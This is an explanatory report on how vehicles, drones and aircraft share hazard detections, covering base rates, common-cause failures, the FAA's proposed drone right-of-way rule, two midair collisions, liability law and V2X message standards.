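# Sharing perception and trust between AI systems and humans in multi-agent deployments

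## Shared sensing and why it needs trust

Shared sensing means acting on hazards that somebody else has detected. Cars, aircraft, robots, software agents and people all do it when one party reports what it has observed and another brakes, turns or waits in response. A shared signal is any message, broadcast, light, alarm or spoken answer that one party uses to tell another about the world or about itself. Own sensing is whatever a machine or person detects without shared signals. Engineers call it cooperative perception when vehicles exchange sensor data or lists of detected objects so that each has information about things outside its own view. The messages usually travel by V2X (vehicle-to-everything) radio, which links vehicles with each other, with roadside equipment and with other road users.

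At a junction where traffic keeps to the right, a car is about to turn left across the oncoming lane. A parked lorry blocks its view of another car coming straight on at 50 km/h. A third car, waiting in the side street, can see the oncoming car clearly and sends a message giving its speed and its position, 40 metres from the junction. The turning car can wait safely, but if it goes, the two cars may well collide three seconds later.

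### What the third car adds

The turning car's own equipment helps little here. Volvo Cars' *Assistance during collision risks in crossing traffic* describes a function that helps drivers in this manoeuvre, but the function requires the oncoming vehicle to be inside the sector it can analyse and to have its headlights on.

Human drivers get the same turn wrong. Choi (2010), in *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes*, analysed American crashes that investigators had examined on the scene between 2005 and 2007. Of about 757,000 intersection crashes attributed to drivers, 7.8 percent (about 59,000) had "turned with obstructed view" as the critical reason, which was statistically associated with left turns at signals and stop signs. Another 44.1 percent were attributed to inadequate surveillance. A message might have helped some of those drivers too, as might a better sensor on their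 own car, but no sensor on a turning car can see through a lorry that blocks the driver's view.

A cautious driver can stop and creep forward when the view is blocked, so one benefit of sharing perception is less delay. *Share the Unseen* (Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) simulated a left turn in which a building and a passing vehicle blocked an automated car's view, while a roadside sensor reported which areas in its own view were empty. A car that treated every unseen spot as possibly occupied came to a full stop. Adding the roadside sensor changed nothing, because the passing vehicle hid the same stretch of lane from both. Without the sensor, a car that remembered which stretches it had seen empty, and worked out which of them no hidden vehicle could have reached since, slowed down but did not stop. The car crossed at its target speed only when it had both the memory and the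 sensor. All four versions avoid collisions by design, provided that other traffic keeps to the assumed rules, so they differ in how much the car is delayed.

How much sharing reduces danger depends on how many vehicles take part. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, took recorded traffic from intersections in four Chinese cities and from American roads, and gave each moment in which one road user was hidden from another a risk weight

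P = min(1, k·Δv / d²),

where Δv is the relative speed, d the distance, and k a coefficient that grows when the two paths threaten to cross. They added up the weights over each unbroken hidden spell and kept the worst spell for every road user. At the Chinese intersections, unprotected left turns were the main source of conflict between vehicles.

Wang and colleagues then simulated sharing. In dense Changchun traffic, the average of the worst tenth of these vehicle-to-vehicle risk scores fell to 92 percent of its original level with a quarter of vehicles connected, 82 percent with half, 64 percent with three quarters and 42 percent with nine tenths. It fell to about 1 percent only when every vehicle was connected. On one merging lane in the American data, a quarter of the risk remained even with full participation, because some vehicles were hidden from all the others. The simulation assumed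 that messages arrive instantly and measured modelled risk rather than crashes, so real gains are probably smaller. More encouragingly, when vehicles outside the network could still receive warnings, 25 percent participation reduced risk more than 75 percent participation did without those warnings.

None of this lets the turning car see behind the lorry. The message is valuable because it describes a place the car's own sensors cannot reach, so the car cannot use them to confirm it. Authentication proves that a message came from the holder of a given credential and that nobody altered it, but a properly identified car can still be wrong. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of collision avoidance assumes that any space a sender reports as free is truly free.

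The two possible errors also differ in severity. If the third car reports a vehicle that does not exist, the turning car waits unnecessarily, but if the third car reports an empty lane when a vehicle is in it, the turning car drives into that vehicle's path.

### Four kinds of signal

The simplest signal is a sender's own position. If the hidden car broadcasts its position and speed, the turning car doesn't need another observer to detect it. Aircraft do this with ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), and vehicles have a standard message for it. But both vehicles must have the equipment, which a planning sheet on left-turn assistance by the Maryland State Highway Administration (2020) lists as a pitfall. If a random quarter of cars have it, only one pair in sixteen can use it.

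A hazard warning names an event, such as ice, a breakdown or an animal on the road, and its location. It is short and easy to pass on to a driver, but vague. For example, "vehicle approaching junction" would alert the turning car without providing enough information to determine whether it has time to turn.

Lists of detected objects give the position and movement of whatever the sender's sensors have picked up. The third car sends such a list in the left-turn case. Huang, Liu and colleagues give another example in *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving*, where a parked food truck hides a running child from a hatchback. Another car detects the child and sends the child's movement to the hatchback, which slows down. Neither the child nor the hidden car at the junction needs a radio, because another car detects them. But the receiver depends on the sender's detector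 and on the sender's estimate of its own position, and an error in that estimate shifts every object on the list.

The receiver can start the exchange by asking a question. An automated car stuck behind the lorry might ask a remote assistant whether the lorry is parked or about to move off. A remote assistant is a person who answers such questions from a distance but doesn't drive the car. The answer can include a judgement about the scene, which a list of positions lacks, but it takes seconds, and that is a long time when a car is 40 metres away.

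### How a signal fails

The turning car may receive no signal because the third car has no radio, because somebody is jamming the channel (blocking it so that receivers get nothing usable), or because there is no third car. The turning car can't tell these cases apart. A sender can remove some of the ambiguity by listing the areas it has checked and found clear, as the roadside sensor in the simulated left turn does. The car can then treat any area the sender doesn't mention as unknown.

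A late signal was accurate when the sender measured it. At 50 km/h the hidden car covers 7 metres in half a second, so a position that is half a second old is wrong by more than the length of most cars. Lateness is the easiest of these faults to handle if the message carries a time stamp and both parties share a clock. The receiver can then calculate how far any vehicle could have moved since the measurement and treat that much more of the road as possibly occupied.

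Honest senders can send mistaken signals. The third car's camera may miss a grey car in rain or mistake a reflection for a vehicle. The car may also place itself two metres too far left and so report the oncoming car in the wrong lane. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) describes trials of cooperative systems on 32 routes, some with delayed messages and some with errors in the sender's position and heading, and reports potential vulnerabilities in key components.

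A deliberately false signal may come from someone who pretends to be another source (spoofing), or from a sender with a genuine identity who invents an object or leaves out a real one (fabrication). The message may be identical to an honest mistake, but the timing differs. Honest mistakes depend on weather, distance and equipment, so a sender's record helps predict how reliable its next report will be. The record is less useful for predicting deliberate deception, because a liar can report accurately for a year and then send a false report when it matters most.

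### How often a warning is right

Suppose the turning car makes this turn 1,000 times and a hidden car is close enough to matter on 20 of them. That 2 percent is the base rate, the frequency of the hazard before anyone reports anything. Suppose also that the third car detects and reports 95 percent of the hidden cars and misses the other 5 percent. It also sends false alarms on 5 percent of the turns when the lane is empty.

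| | Hidden car | Empty lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| No warning | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 warnings (28 percent) are correct, although most people would call this sender 95 percent accurate. This is due more to the rarity of hidden cars than to the detector. Empty lanes are so much more common that a 5 percent error rate on them produces more false warnings than true ones. For even half the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 2 percent.

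A second reporting car helps much less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Over 100,000 such turns there would be 2,000 hidden cars, and one reporting car would miss 100 of them. Two reporting cars with independent errors would together miss only 5. But suppose fog covers 4 percent of the turns and blinds both cameras each time. Each car still misses 5 percent of the hidden cars overall, but together they now miss about 80. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several detectors fail at once. The second car now prevents about 20 misses instead of 95, so the fog removes about four fifths of its benefit. Two cars of the same model running the same faulty software would also fail together, even on a clear day.

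### Two meanings of trust

In shared sensing, "trust" means two things. In a machine, it is a score that the receiver keeps for a sender or a report and uses to weigh or reject incoming reports. In a person, it is an attitude, such as a readiness to brake when a dashboard light comes on. Both should match how reliable the sender is. If a machine's scores are treated as probabilities, about nine in ten reports in a class scored 0.9 should turn out to be true. Drivers trust a system too much if they brake for every alert from a poor one, and too little if they ignore a good one.

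In the numerical case, even a well-informed receiver could not settle on a single figure for the third car, because its warnings are right 28 percent of the time and its silence 99.9 percent of the time. The right policy is still to wait at every warning, since a 28 percent chance of a collision is intolerable and waiting takes a few seconds. A machine can follow that policy on the thousandth turn as it did on the first, but a person probably would not. Åsa Haglund, Volvo's head of safety, told Autocar in *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals, cyclists* that drivers stop trusting a system "if every second time it doesn't make sense". By that standard, drivers would stop trusting the third car's warnings, which are wrong more than two times in three. This is a carmaker's judgement rather than a measured threshold, but it shows why a signal good enough for a machine may be useless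 to a driver.

### Two systems on the road

Ordinary cars already share sensing in this way. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* (2025) reports that the company had built more than two million vehicles for Europe with Car2X, its name for direct radio between vehicles and roadside equipment. Volkswagen calls Car2X a "virtual sensor". The radio has a range of up to 800 metres and needs no mobile network. It carries warnings of queues, accidents, roadworks and approaching emergency vehicles, and the senders include over 1,000 roadworks trailers on German motorways. Most warnings only appear on the driver's display, but the optional Travel Assist can slow the car for the end of a queue that is not yet in sight, acting on a report that neither the car nor the driver can check.

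Volvo's system sends its reports through the cloud. On 26 August 2026, Volvo Cars announced new alerts for large animals, pedestrians and cyclists on or near highways, roadworks, and accidents ahead. They cover the EX60, EX90 and ES90 models in Europe, the United States and Canada. Timing varies by model, and according to Auto Express' *New Volvo connected car tech can warn other cars of pedestrians*, the company had yet to confirm when the features would become available. Volvo says more than one million of its cars have connected safety activated. Volkswagen's larger figure is not comparable because it counts cars built, including those whose main user has not switched Car2X on. Neither company's statement includes a figure for crashes avoided.

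Both fleets are a small share of European traffic. That would matter a lot at the junction with the lorry, where the left turn needs a fleet car in the right place at the right second. It matters less for ice, because one car that detects a slippery bend can help everyone who comes by in the next quarter of an hour.

Volvo's European hazard reports also reach other makes of car. The Next Web's *Volvo's electric cars can now warn you about a deer* (2026) describes Data for Road Safety, a pool in which BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo share hazard reports with mapping firms and road authorities from eight EU states. Volvo has not disclosed the source of its alerts in North America. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their safety stars, has given points for taking part in the pool. According to Intertraffic's *Connected vehicle safety*, a manufacturer that wants those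 points must contribute its own data and may not exclude any data that other members supply. Deciding how much weight to give each report is harder, because members are not equally good at detecting every hazard. Cars can detect a slippery surface with their own sensors, but information about roadworks has to come from road authorities, with cars serving only as a secondary check.

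## Deciding who must detect which hazard

At the junction with the parked lorry, any of the three cars could have been given the job of revealing the hidden car. Road law generally leaves the duty to detect it with the turning driver, so any message that arrives is extra help. Aviation has had to divide the duty more explicitly. American regulators are now changing that division for drones, and the parties are publicly arguing over who should pay.

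### Four ways to divide the watch

In the oldest arrangement, which pilots call see-and-avoid, everyone looks out for everyone else. It works even if the other aircraft has no electrical power, so it covers balloons and gliders too. But the person with the duty may be unable to carry it out. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, AOPA (2025), which represents 300,000 American pilots, cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled pilots' chance of spotting a small drone while flying near airports at 60 to 160 knots. The estimated chance was far below 50 percent in every case, and well under 10 percent for drones of the size that hobbyists fly.

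Alternatively, aircraft can broadcast their positions to each other. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position, altitude and speed, and ADS-B In receives these broadcasts from other aircraft. In *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, drone operators generally called ADS-B In the most effective way to detect aircraft that broadcast. One said its drones detect them from a few miles away. The broadcasts come at least once a second, whereas a radar sweeps every 5 to 12 seconds. An aircraft at 100 knots travels roughly 250 to 600 metres between sweeps.

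But a listener learns nothing about an aircraft that stays silent, and aircraft stay silent for many reasons. AOPA counts at least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States without an electrical system. Some pilots refuse to transmit because they fear the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the police could use the broadcasts to enforce noise rules. The FAA lets some aircraft on sensitive government missions turn off their transmitters. Hills block the signal at low altitude, and transmitters break. An attacker can also spoof a position.

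A drone can receive a helicopter's position, but the helicopter's pilot has no dependable way to receive the drone's. The FAA restricts drones' use of ADS-B Out, partly because so many drones could saturate the frequency. Drones instead broadcast Remote ID over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but the FAA did not design it for pilots, and its range varies greatly between units.

A third party can watch for hazards on everyone's behalf, as air traffic controllers do with radar and as the roadside sensor did in the simulated left turn. One good installation serves even aircraft that carry no equipment, and its operator pays for it, but it covers only the area where it was built. Stakeholders told GAO that ground radar works around the clock and does better than cameras at night, but can have a short range and is hard to move. When a single watcher is overloaded or loses contact, everyone relying on that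 watcher loses protection at the same time.

Duties can also overlap. Private pilots' groups want drones to carry what they call ADS-B "Plus", which combines a receiver to detect aircraft that broadcast their position with a camera, microphone or radar to detect those that don't. Overlap costs the most and can produce contradictory instructions. People may also look less carefully when they believe something else is monitoring the same hazard.

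However detection duties are assigned, someone bears the burden of an aircraft that doesn't transmit. Its owner can buy a transmitter or give way, or other aircraft can carry sensors that detect it. If neither happens, the people aboard bear the risk, which never appears in anyone's budget.

### The American proposal for drones

Part 107, the current US rules for small drones, requires a drone to give way to all other aircraft and stay within its operator's sight. Anyone who wants to fly farther needs a waiver and must explain how the operator will detect other traffic. GAO found that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025, most of them relying on ADS-B In. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a standing rule for deliveries, crop work, surveying and other flights beyond the operator's sight (FAA, 2025).

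The proposal reverses the usual priority. According to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice reopening the proposal for comment, a Part 108 drone would have right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. The drone would have to yield to:

- an aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- any aircraft in Class B or C airspace, the controlled zones around busier airports
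- an aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- an aircraft over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind

The drone would also need a way to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas.

Suppose a delivery drone crosses the path of a crop-spraying plane over open farmland. If the plane has ADS-B Out switched on, the drone's receiver detects it and the drone moves out of the way. If the plane has no transmitter, its pilot must give way to a drone that the pilot will probably never see, and the drone may carry nothing that could detect the plane. The worst case is a transmitter that fails in flight without the pilot noticing. As the proposal is worded, the failure makes the pilot responsible for giving way, but the pilot still expects the drone to yield. The drone's receiver picks up nothing, so neither aircraft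 moves out of the way.

Drones would have even stronger priority near buildings and power lines. The FAA proposed to treat the space within 50 feet of a structure as "shielded", where drones would have right of way and lighter detection duties. AOPA reads the proposal as giving drones priority there even over aircraft that broadcast their position. It says the proposal is based on the assumption that very few crewed aircraft fly that low. In *Part 108*, the helicopter association Vertical Aviation International (VAI) counters that a small sample of its utility operators flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures.

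Drone operators defend the change mainly by citing the weight and cost of onboard sensors. Ambrose's review of the public comments in *Rulemaking Watch* found that many would-be Part 108 operators backed it because priority over silent aircraft would reduce their need for expensive sensors. One drone company told GAO that a heavier drone is more dangerous to any aircraft it hits. The sensors also have faults: microphones pick up wind and motorway noise, and cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports that the delivery company Wing objected to requiring the sensors even in Class B and C airspace and called the requirement "not supported by evidence".

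Amazon's drone business, by contrast, wants every Part 108 drone to carry its own sensors, because transmitters on crewed aircraft will sometimes fail through faults or human error even when properly installed. Amazon already flies with such sensors, so a mandate would probably cost it less than it would cost some competitors. But it can point to flights on which its drones detected crewed aircraft and moved out of the way.

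Crewed-aviation groups start from the principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way. Many drones can stop in mid-air, unlike balloons. AIN (2026) reported that balloon operators complained they would have to yield to drones unless they carried a device that nobody yet makes. AOPA adds that the newcomer should pay, as owners of crewed aircraft paid for earlier equipment mandates. It also points out that right of way would change with the population category of the ground below, and that a pilot may not know when that category changes. AOPA supports cheap portable transmitters and wants the FAA to subsidise them, but it objects to making right of way depend on them.

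The weak point in this position is technical, because a duty to detect every silent aircraft everywhere requires a sensor that works everywhere. The FAA noted that the commenters who wanted to put more of the burden on drones had not offered solutions to the practical problems that others raised.

Still, the duty to detect should depend on which imperfect lookout is better, the pilot or the drone's camera. The Embry-Riddle figures imply that in 100 conflicts between a drone and a silent aircraft, the pilot would fail to see the drone in more than 50, or more than 90 if the drone is very small. A camera that missed the aircraft in 40 would be poor but still better than the pilot. The study modelled flights near airports, and a large delivery drone is easier to see than a hobby model, so the camera's real advantage may be smaller. Leaving the duty with the pilot alone would make sense only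 if the camera had no advantage.

The opposing camps have made some similar proposals. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) suggested that if every aircraft had to broadcast and drones carried detect-and-avoid equipment, drones could simply yield to everyone below 500 feet. Ambrose reports that the Commercial Drone Alliance also wants all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast, and would have drones yield to those that do. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out at those heights but decided against it because of the cost.

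FAA returned to the subject in January 2026. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments that it counted had discussed right of way, so it reopened the consultation for 14 days with seven questions. It asked:

1. which alternatives to ADS-B Out are available today, and whether they can alert the user to a fault
2. whether regulators have approved them for the same purposes as ADS-B Out, and whether they can keep the user anonymous
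3. how quickly they could reach the American market once a standard exists
4. whether they should meet the same performance requirements as ADS-B Out
5. whether an existing industry standard, DO-282C, would be suitable
6. what drawbacks a compulsory fault indicator might have
7. whether crewed aircraft could make themselves electronically detectable in some other way

All of these concern equipment for the crewed aircraft. The FAA did not ask how well a drone could detect a silent crewed aircraft, although that is what Wing and Amazon disagree about. The fault indicator would at least help the crop-sprayer whose transmitter has failed. Most commenters supported the indicator, according to Ambrose, but the Air Line Pilots Association warned that it could distract pilots or give them a false sense of security.

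GAO's audit, published a week after the notice, suggests that the equipment will not be available soon. FAA already has a standard for a simpler beacon than ADS-B Out, but no manufacturer has produced one, partly because of the cost. Government tests of portable ADS-B units in 2024 found that the signal can weaken depending on the unit's position in the cockpit, the direction it points and the aircraft's construction, and that these losses can multiply. AOPA also noted that the proposed portable devices would transmit only to other aircraft, not to ground stations, yet the proposal does not explicitly require drones to carry a receiver. A drone that gets its traffic data from the ground would therefore miss the aircraft using these devices.

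FAA seems to have been aware of the difficulty. In 2022, an advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without transmitters should yield to drones. FAA told GAO that the recommendation did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and defence flights that have it switched off. FAA wants an airspace in which all users share their positions electronically, with the first systems working by about 2035. GAO criticised FAA for not identifying who would do what, and by when, to include drones in that airspace. It recommended that FAA do so, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

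Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. AVweb reported that on 3 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. Ambrose expected the final version to reaffirm the right of way of crewed aircraft, at least in low airspace with mixed traffic. Until the rule is issued, operators need waivers or exemptions.

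### What a second detector adds

Wing and Amazon disagree about the value of a second detector. Suppose a drone's receiver and its camera each miss 10 percent of the aircraft they should detect. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same aircraft in 1 percent of encounters (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a common cause, like the fog that blinded both cameras at the junction. That cause produces a joint miss in 1 percent of encounters. The remaining misses, 9 percent for each detector, coincide by chance in another 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 percent. The total is about 1.8 percent, so a fairly small overlap almost doubles the number of aircraft that neither detector catches.

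For *n* detectors that each miss a share *q* of aircraft, with a share β of those misses due to a common cause, the joint miss rate is approximately

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

Safety engineers call this the beta-factor model. With *q* at 10 percent, it gives these numbers of undetected aircraft per 1,000 encounters:

| Share of misses with a common cause | One detector | Two detectors | Three detectors |
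|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 11 |
| 30% | 100 | 35 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adding detectors never brings the figure below βq. At 30 percent, a third detector saves only 5 aircraft per 1,000, so the money would be better spent finding out what the first two have in common.

An ADS-B receiver and a camera share fairly few causes of failure. Jamming or spoofing GPS can disable ADS-B over a wide area, but FAA officials told GAO that a camera, microphone or radar could still detect aircraft in those conditions. Cloud affects the camera but not the receiver. Two drones of the same model, however, may fail in the same way. In 2025, two Amazon drones flew into the same crane boom in Arizona within minutes of each other. AOPA declined to speculate about the cause but thought the two collisions suggested a systemic problem.

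An average miss rate also hides which aircraft a detector misses. A receiver can perform very well across all traffic and still miss every glider without a transmitter, even though such aircraft most need the drone to detect them. The drone must then rely on its camera, which has a 10 percent miss rate, and a drone without a camera cannot detect these gliders at all.

### Two collisions

Airliners have had overlapping detectors for decades, and the collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 showed what can happen when those detectors give conflicting results. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were at the same altitude on crossing paths at night. Both carried TCAS, a system that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. When two aircraft with TCAS are at risk of colliding, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other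 to descend.

Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the sequence in its 2004 report. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions began, and all 71 people on board died.

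The crews had relied on the controller to keep them apart, with TCAS as the last resort. But he was working two positions alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had degraded his conflict-warning system and cut the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who could see the danger on their own screens, failed to reach him. He also had no display of TCAS instructions, so he did not know he was contradicting one. The BFU included the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS among the immediate causes, but it also found that the international rules and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory.

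The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS regardless of what a controller says, and the International Civil Aviation Organization added that rule to its procedures in November 2003. TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, so a pilot who obeys someone else, even a better-informed controller, may fly into the manoeuvre that the other aircraft is making. The FAA has funded work on a version for small drones, and its designers will have to decide which instructions take priority when a drone also receives them from a traffic service on the ground.

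The detectors near Washington all fell short on 29 January 2025, though they did not contradict each other. An Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided at 8:48 p.m. close to Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The arrangement depended on the helicopter's crew to see the jet. Under visual separation, pilots who report another aircraft in sight become responsible for staying clear of it. In its final report, NTSB criticised the extensive use of this practice and noted the limits of see-and-avoid, including with night vision goggles. The tower had asked the jet's crew to accept a different runway, and the jet had just turned towards it when the helicopter came down its route along the river. In an analysis sent to Congress,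 NTSB (2026) noted that one controller was handling both the airport's local traffic and the helicopters. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says that a blocked radio transmission to the helicopter and the helicopter's flight above the published altitude also contributed.

Electronic detection added little. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the Black Hawk's ADS-B Out was not working and the jet had no ADS-B In. The jet's collision-avoidance system worked properly but gave no instruction to manoeuvre, because it is designed not to at low altitude. According to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment*, investigators' modelling suggests that an ADS-B-based system could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. In AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*,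 the pilots' union says the crew actually had 19 seconds.

The board's finding of probable cause, which AIN (2026) printed, is mostly about how the FAA had organized the job of watching for other aircraft. The board faulted the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach and for failing to review the route or act on earlier recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation", meaning the decision to depend on people to keep aircraft apart by sight, which they do badly.

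AvBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* singles out one of the board's 50 recommendations, that aircraft should carry ADS-B In wherever the rules already require ADS-B Out. The board had been asking for ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families*. On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate transport committees agreed in principle to require it. The Senate's version sets a deadline of 31 December 2031 and would let lighter private aircraft use cheaper equipment, such as portable receivers. The requirement was not yet law, and AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* describes continuing negotiations over military aircraft. Those negotiations matter because a receiver in the jet is most useful if the helicopter is transmitting.

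The remedy for the Washington collision and the 2025 drone proposal differ in how much they rely on pilots' eyesight. The ADS-B In mandate would give crews a second way to detect aircraft they might not see. Part 108, as proposed, would leave the pilot of an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position to avoid drones by eyesight, even though they are much smaller than a Black Hawk.

### Who answers in law

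Suppose the turning car at the junction is automated and hits the hidden car because the third car wrongly reported an empty lane. In Great Britain, section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the turning car's insurer pay first, because the insured car caused the accident while driving itself. Injured people do not have to prove that anybody was careless. Section 5 allows the insurer to recover the money from whoever else is liable. To recover it from the third car's owner or manufacturer, the insurer would have to show fault or a defect under ordinary law, and it could hardly do so without a stored copy of the message, its time stamp and the sender's credential. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves.

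European Union law addresses the question through product liability. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. It counts software as a product, and a digital service as a component if the product needs the service for one of its functions. The directive gives the example of traffic data supplied continuously to a navigation system. A company that supplies a hazard feed for a carmaker to build into its cars could therefore be liable alongside the carmaker if a defect in the feed causes harm.

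A message from a stranger's car is harder to classify, because the carmaker did not arrange for it and the directive does not treat information as such as a product. The injured person would probably do better to argue that the turning car was itself defective, because it acted on a single report that it could not confirm. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to the one in question, which would help that argument. The carmaker cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage, though it may be able to claim from that party afterwards.

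The United States has no equivalent federal statute for drones, and collision claims would mostly depend on proving negligence. Courts often treat the breach of a safety regulation as evidence of fault, so a right-of-way rule helps determine who pays for a collision as well as who must look out for other aircraft. If the 2025 proposal took effect unchanged, a glider pilot who collided with a drone over farmland could start the case as the party that failed to yield, even if the drone was almost impossible to see.

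## Choosing what to send and combining what arrives

An insurer trying to recover money from the third car's owner would have to show what that car's message contained. The car could have sent raw sensor readings, a partly processed version of them, or a list of the objects it had detected. The choice affects how much radio capacity sharing uses, whether cars of different makes can use each other's data, and which errors the receiver has to correct.

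### Raw data, features or object lists

In early fusion, cars share raw data, and the receiver pools all the measurements and runs its own detector on them. In intermediate fusion, cars exchange features, the grids of numbers that a neural network computes on the way from measurements to detected objects. In late fusion, each car detects objects itself and sends only a list of them.

Object lists need far less radio capacity than raw sensor data. Suppose a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, records a million points a second at 16 bytes each. Sending them all would take 128 Mbit/s. Sending ten lists a second, each with 30 objects at 50 bytes per object, would take 0.12 Mbit/s, about a thousandth as much. A 10 MHz channel with the settings that researchers often simulate carries roughly 10 Mbit/s, shared by all the cars in range, so one car's raw lidar data would not fit. Features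 can need even more capacity than raw data. A grid of 200 by 200 cells with 64 two-byte numbers in each cell, sent ten times a second, would take about 410 Mbit/s. Developers therefore compress the grid or send only part of it, and Huang and colleagues list at least twenty methods for selecting or compressing what a car sends.

In tests on V2V4Real, a set of recordings from two connected cars in Columbus, Ohio, some systems that share features or object lists were more accurate than sharing raw data, even though a sender of raw data discards nothing. *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025) reprints the benchmark's scores for average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more vehicles with fewer false alarms. A detection counts if its box overlaps the true one by at least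 half. One car alone scored 39.8. Sharing object lists raised that to 55.0, raw data to 59.7, and the best of the feature-sharing systems to 66.5. But the paper's own object-list method scored 70.2, partly because it started from a better detector. The gap between the two object-list methods was larger than the gap between the benchmark's object-list and best feature-sharing systems, so accuracy alone is a weak reason to send features.

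Compatibility is a strong reason not to send features. A receiver can only use them if its network works in much the same way as the sender's, and Redmill and Srinivasan note that carmakers might have to disclose proprietary details to make that possible. Even a software update at one company could break compatibility. A message such as "car, 53 metres ahead, 14 m/s" avoids this problem because it means the same thing in every make of car.

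Object lists are also the easiest to check quickly. A receiver can test whether a reported car moves in a physically possible way and whether the receiver's own sensors show anything at that position. It can't do this with features, which have no meaning outside the network. With raw data it can repeat the whole detection, if it has the computing power. But an object list leaves out the evidence. If the third car's detection software misclassifies a reflection as a vehicle, the list includes that vehicle without the camera image that could reveal the error.

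| What the sender shares | Radio load | V2V4Real score | Use between makers | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Very high | 59.7 | Needs known sensor formats and calibration | Thorough but slow |
| Features | High unless compressed | Up to 66.5 | Needs compatible networks | Hard |
| Object list | Low | 55.0, or 70.2 with a better detector and merging method | Needs only a common format | Quick, but without the underlying evidence |

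The European and American standards both use object lists. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, attribute this to the limited radio spectrum.

### What the messages contain

The European format is the Collective Perception Message, which ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) defines. ETSI is the European standards body for telecommunications. A message can contain:

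- the sender's position and a reference time, plus the direction it faces if it is a vehicle
- a description of its sensors and the area each one covers
- regions where its view is currently better or worse than that description implies
- the objects it has detected

Each object in the message has a temporary number, a position and a time of measurement. Speed, acceleration, size and direction are optional, and the sender may list several possible types for an object, with a probability for each. The sender signs the message so that receivers can verify where it came from.

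Every position or speed must come with its uncertainty, which ETSI expresses as a range at 95 percent confidence. For normally distributed errors, that range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the reported value, so a sender whose error has a standard deviation of 1 metre reports about 2 metres. A receiver that mistakes the 2 metres for the standard deviation will give the report only about a quarter of the correct weight.

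The American counterpart is J3224, *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), from the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines a service through which vehicles and roadside units describe the objects they detect. The US Federal Highway Administration is researching its use at junctions with traffic lights, where a roadside camera could reveal a pedestrian a driver cannot see.

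### When an object goes into the message

According to Mohammadisarab and colleagues, SAE's approach is to include every detected object. ETSI allows this too, but recommends that vehicles be more selective. By default, a vehicle reviews its list every 100 milliseconds to 1 second. It includes another vehicle if any of these conditions holds:

- it has detected the vehicle for the first time since the last review
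- the vehicle has moved more than 4 metres since the sender last reported it
- its speed has changed by more than 0.5 m/s
- its direction has changed by at least 4 degrees
- a second has passed since the last report

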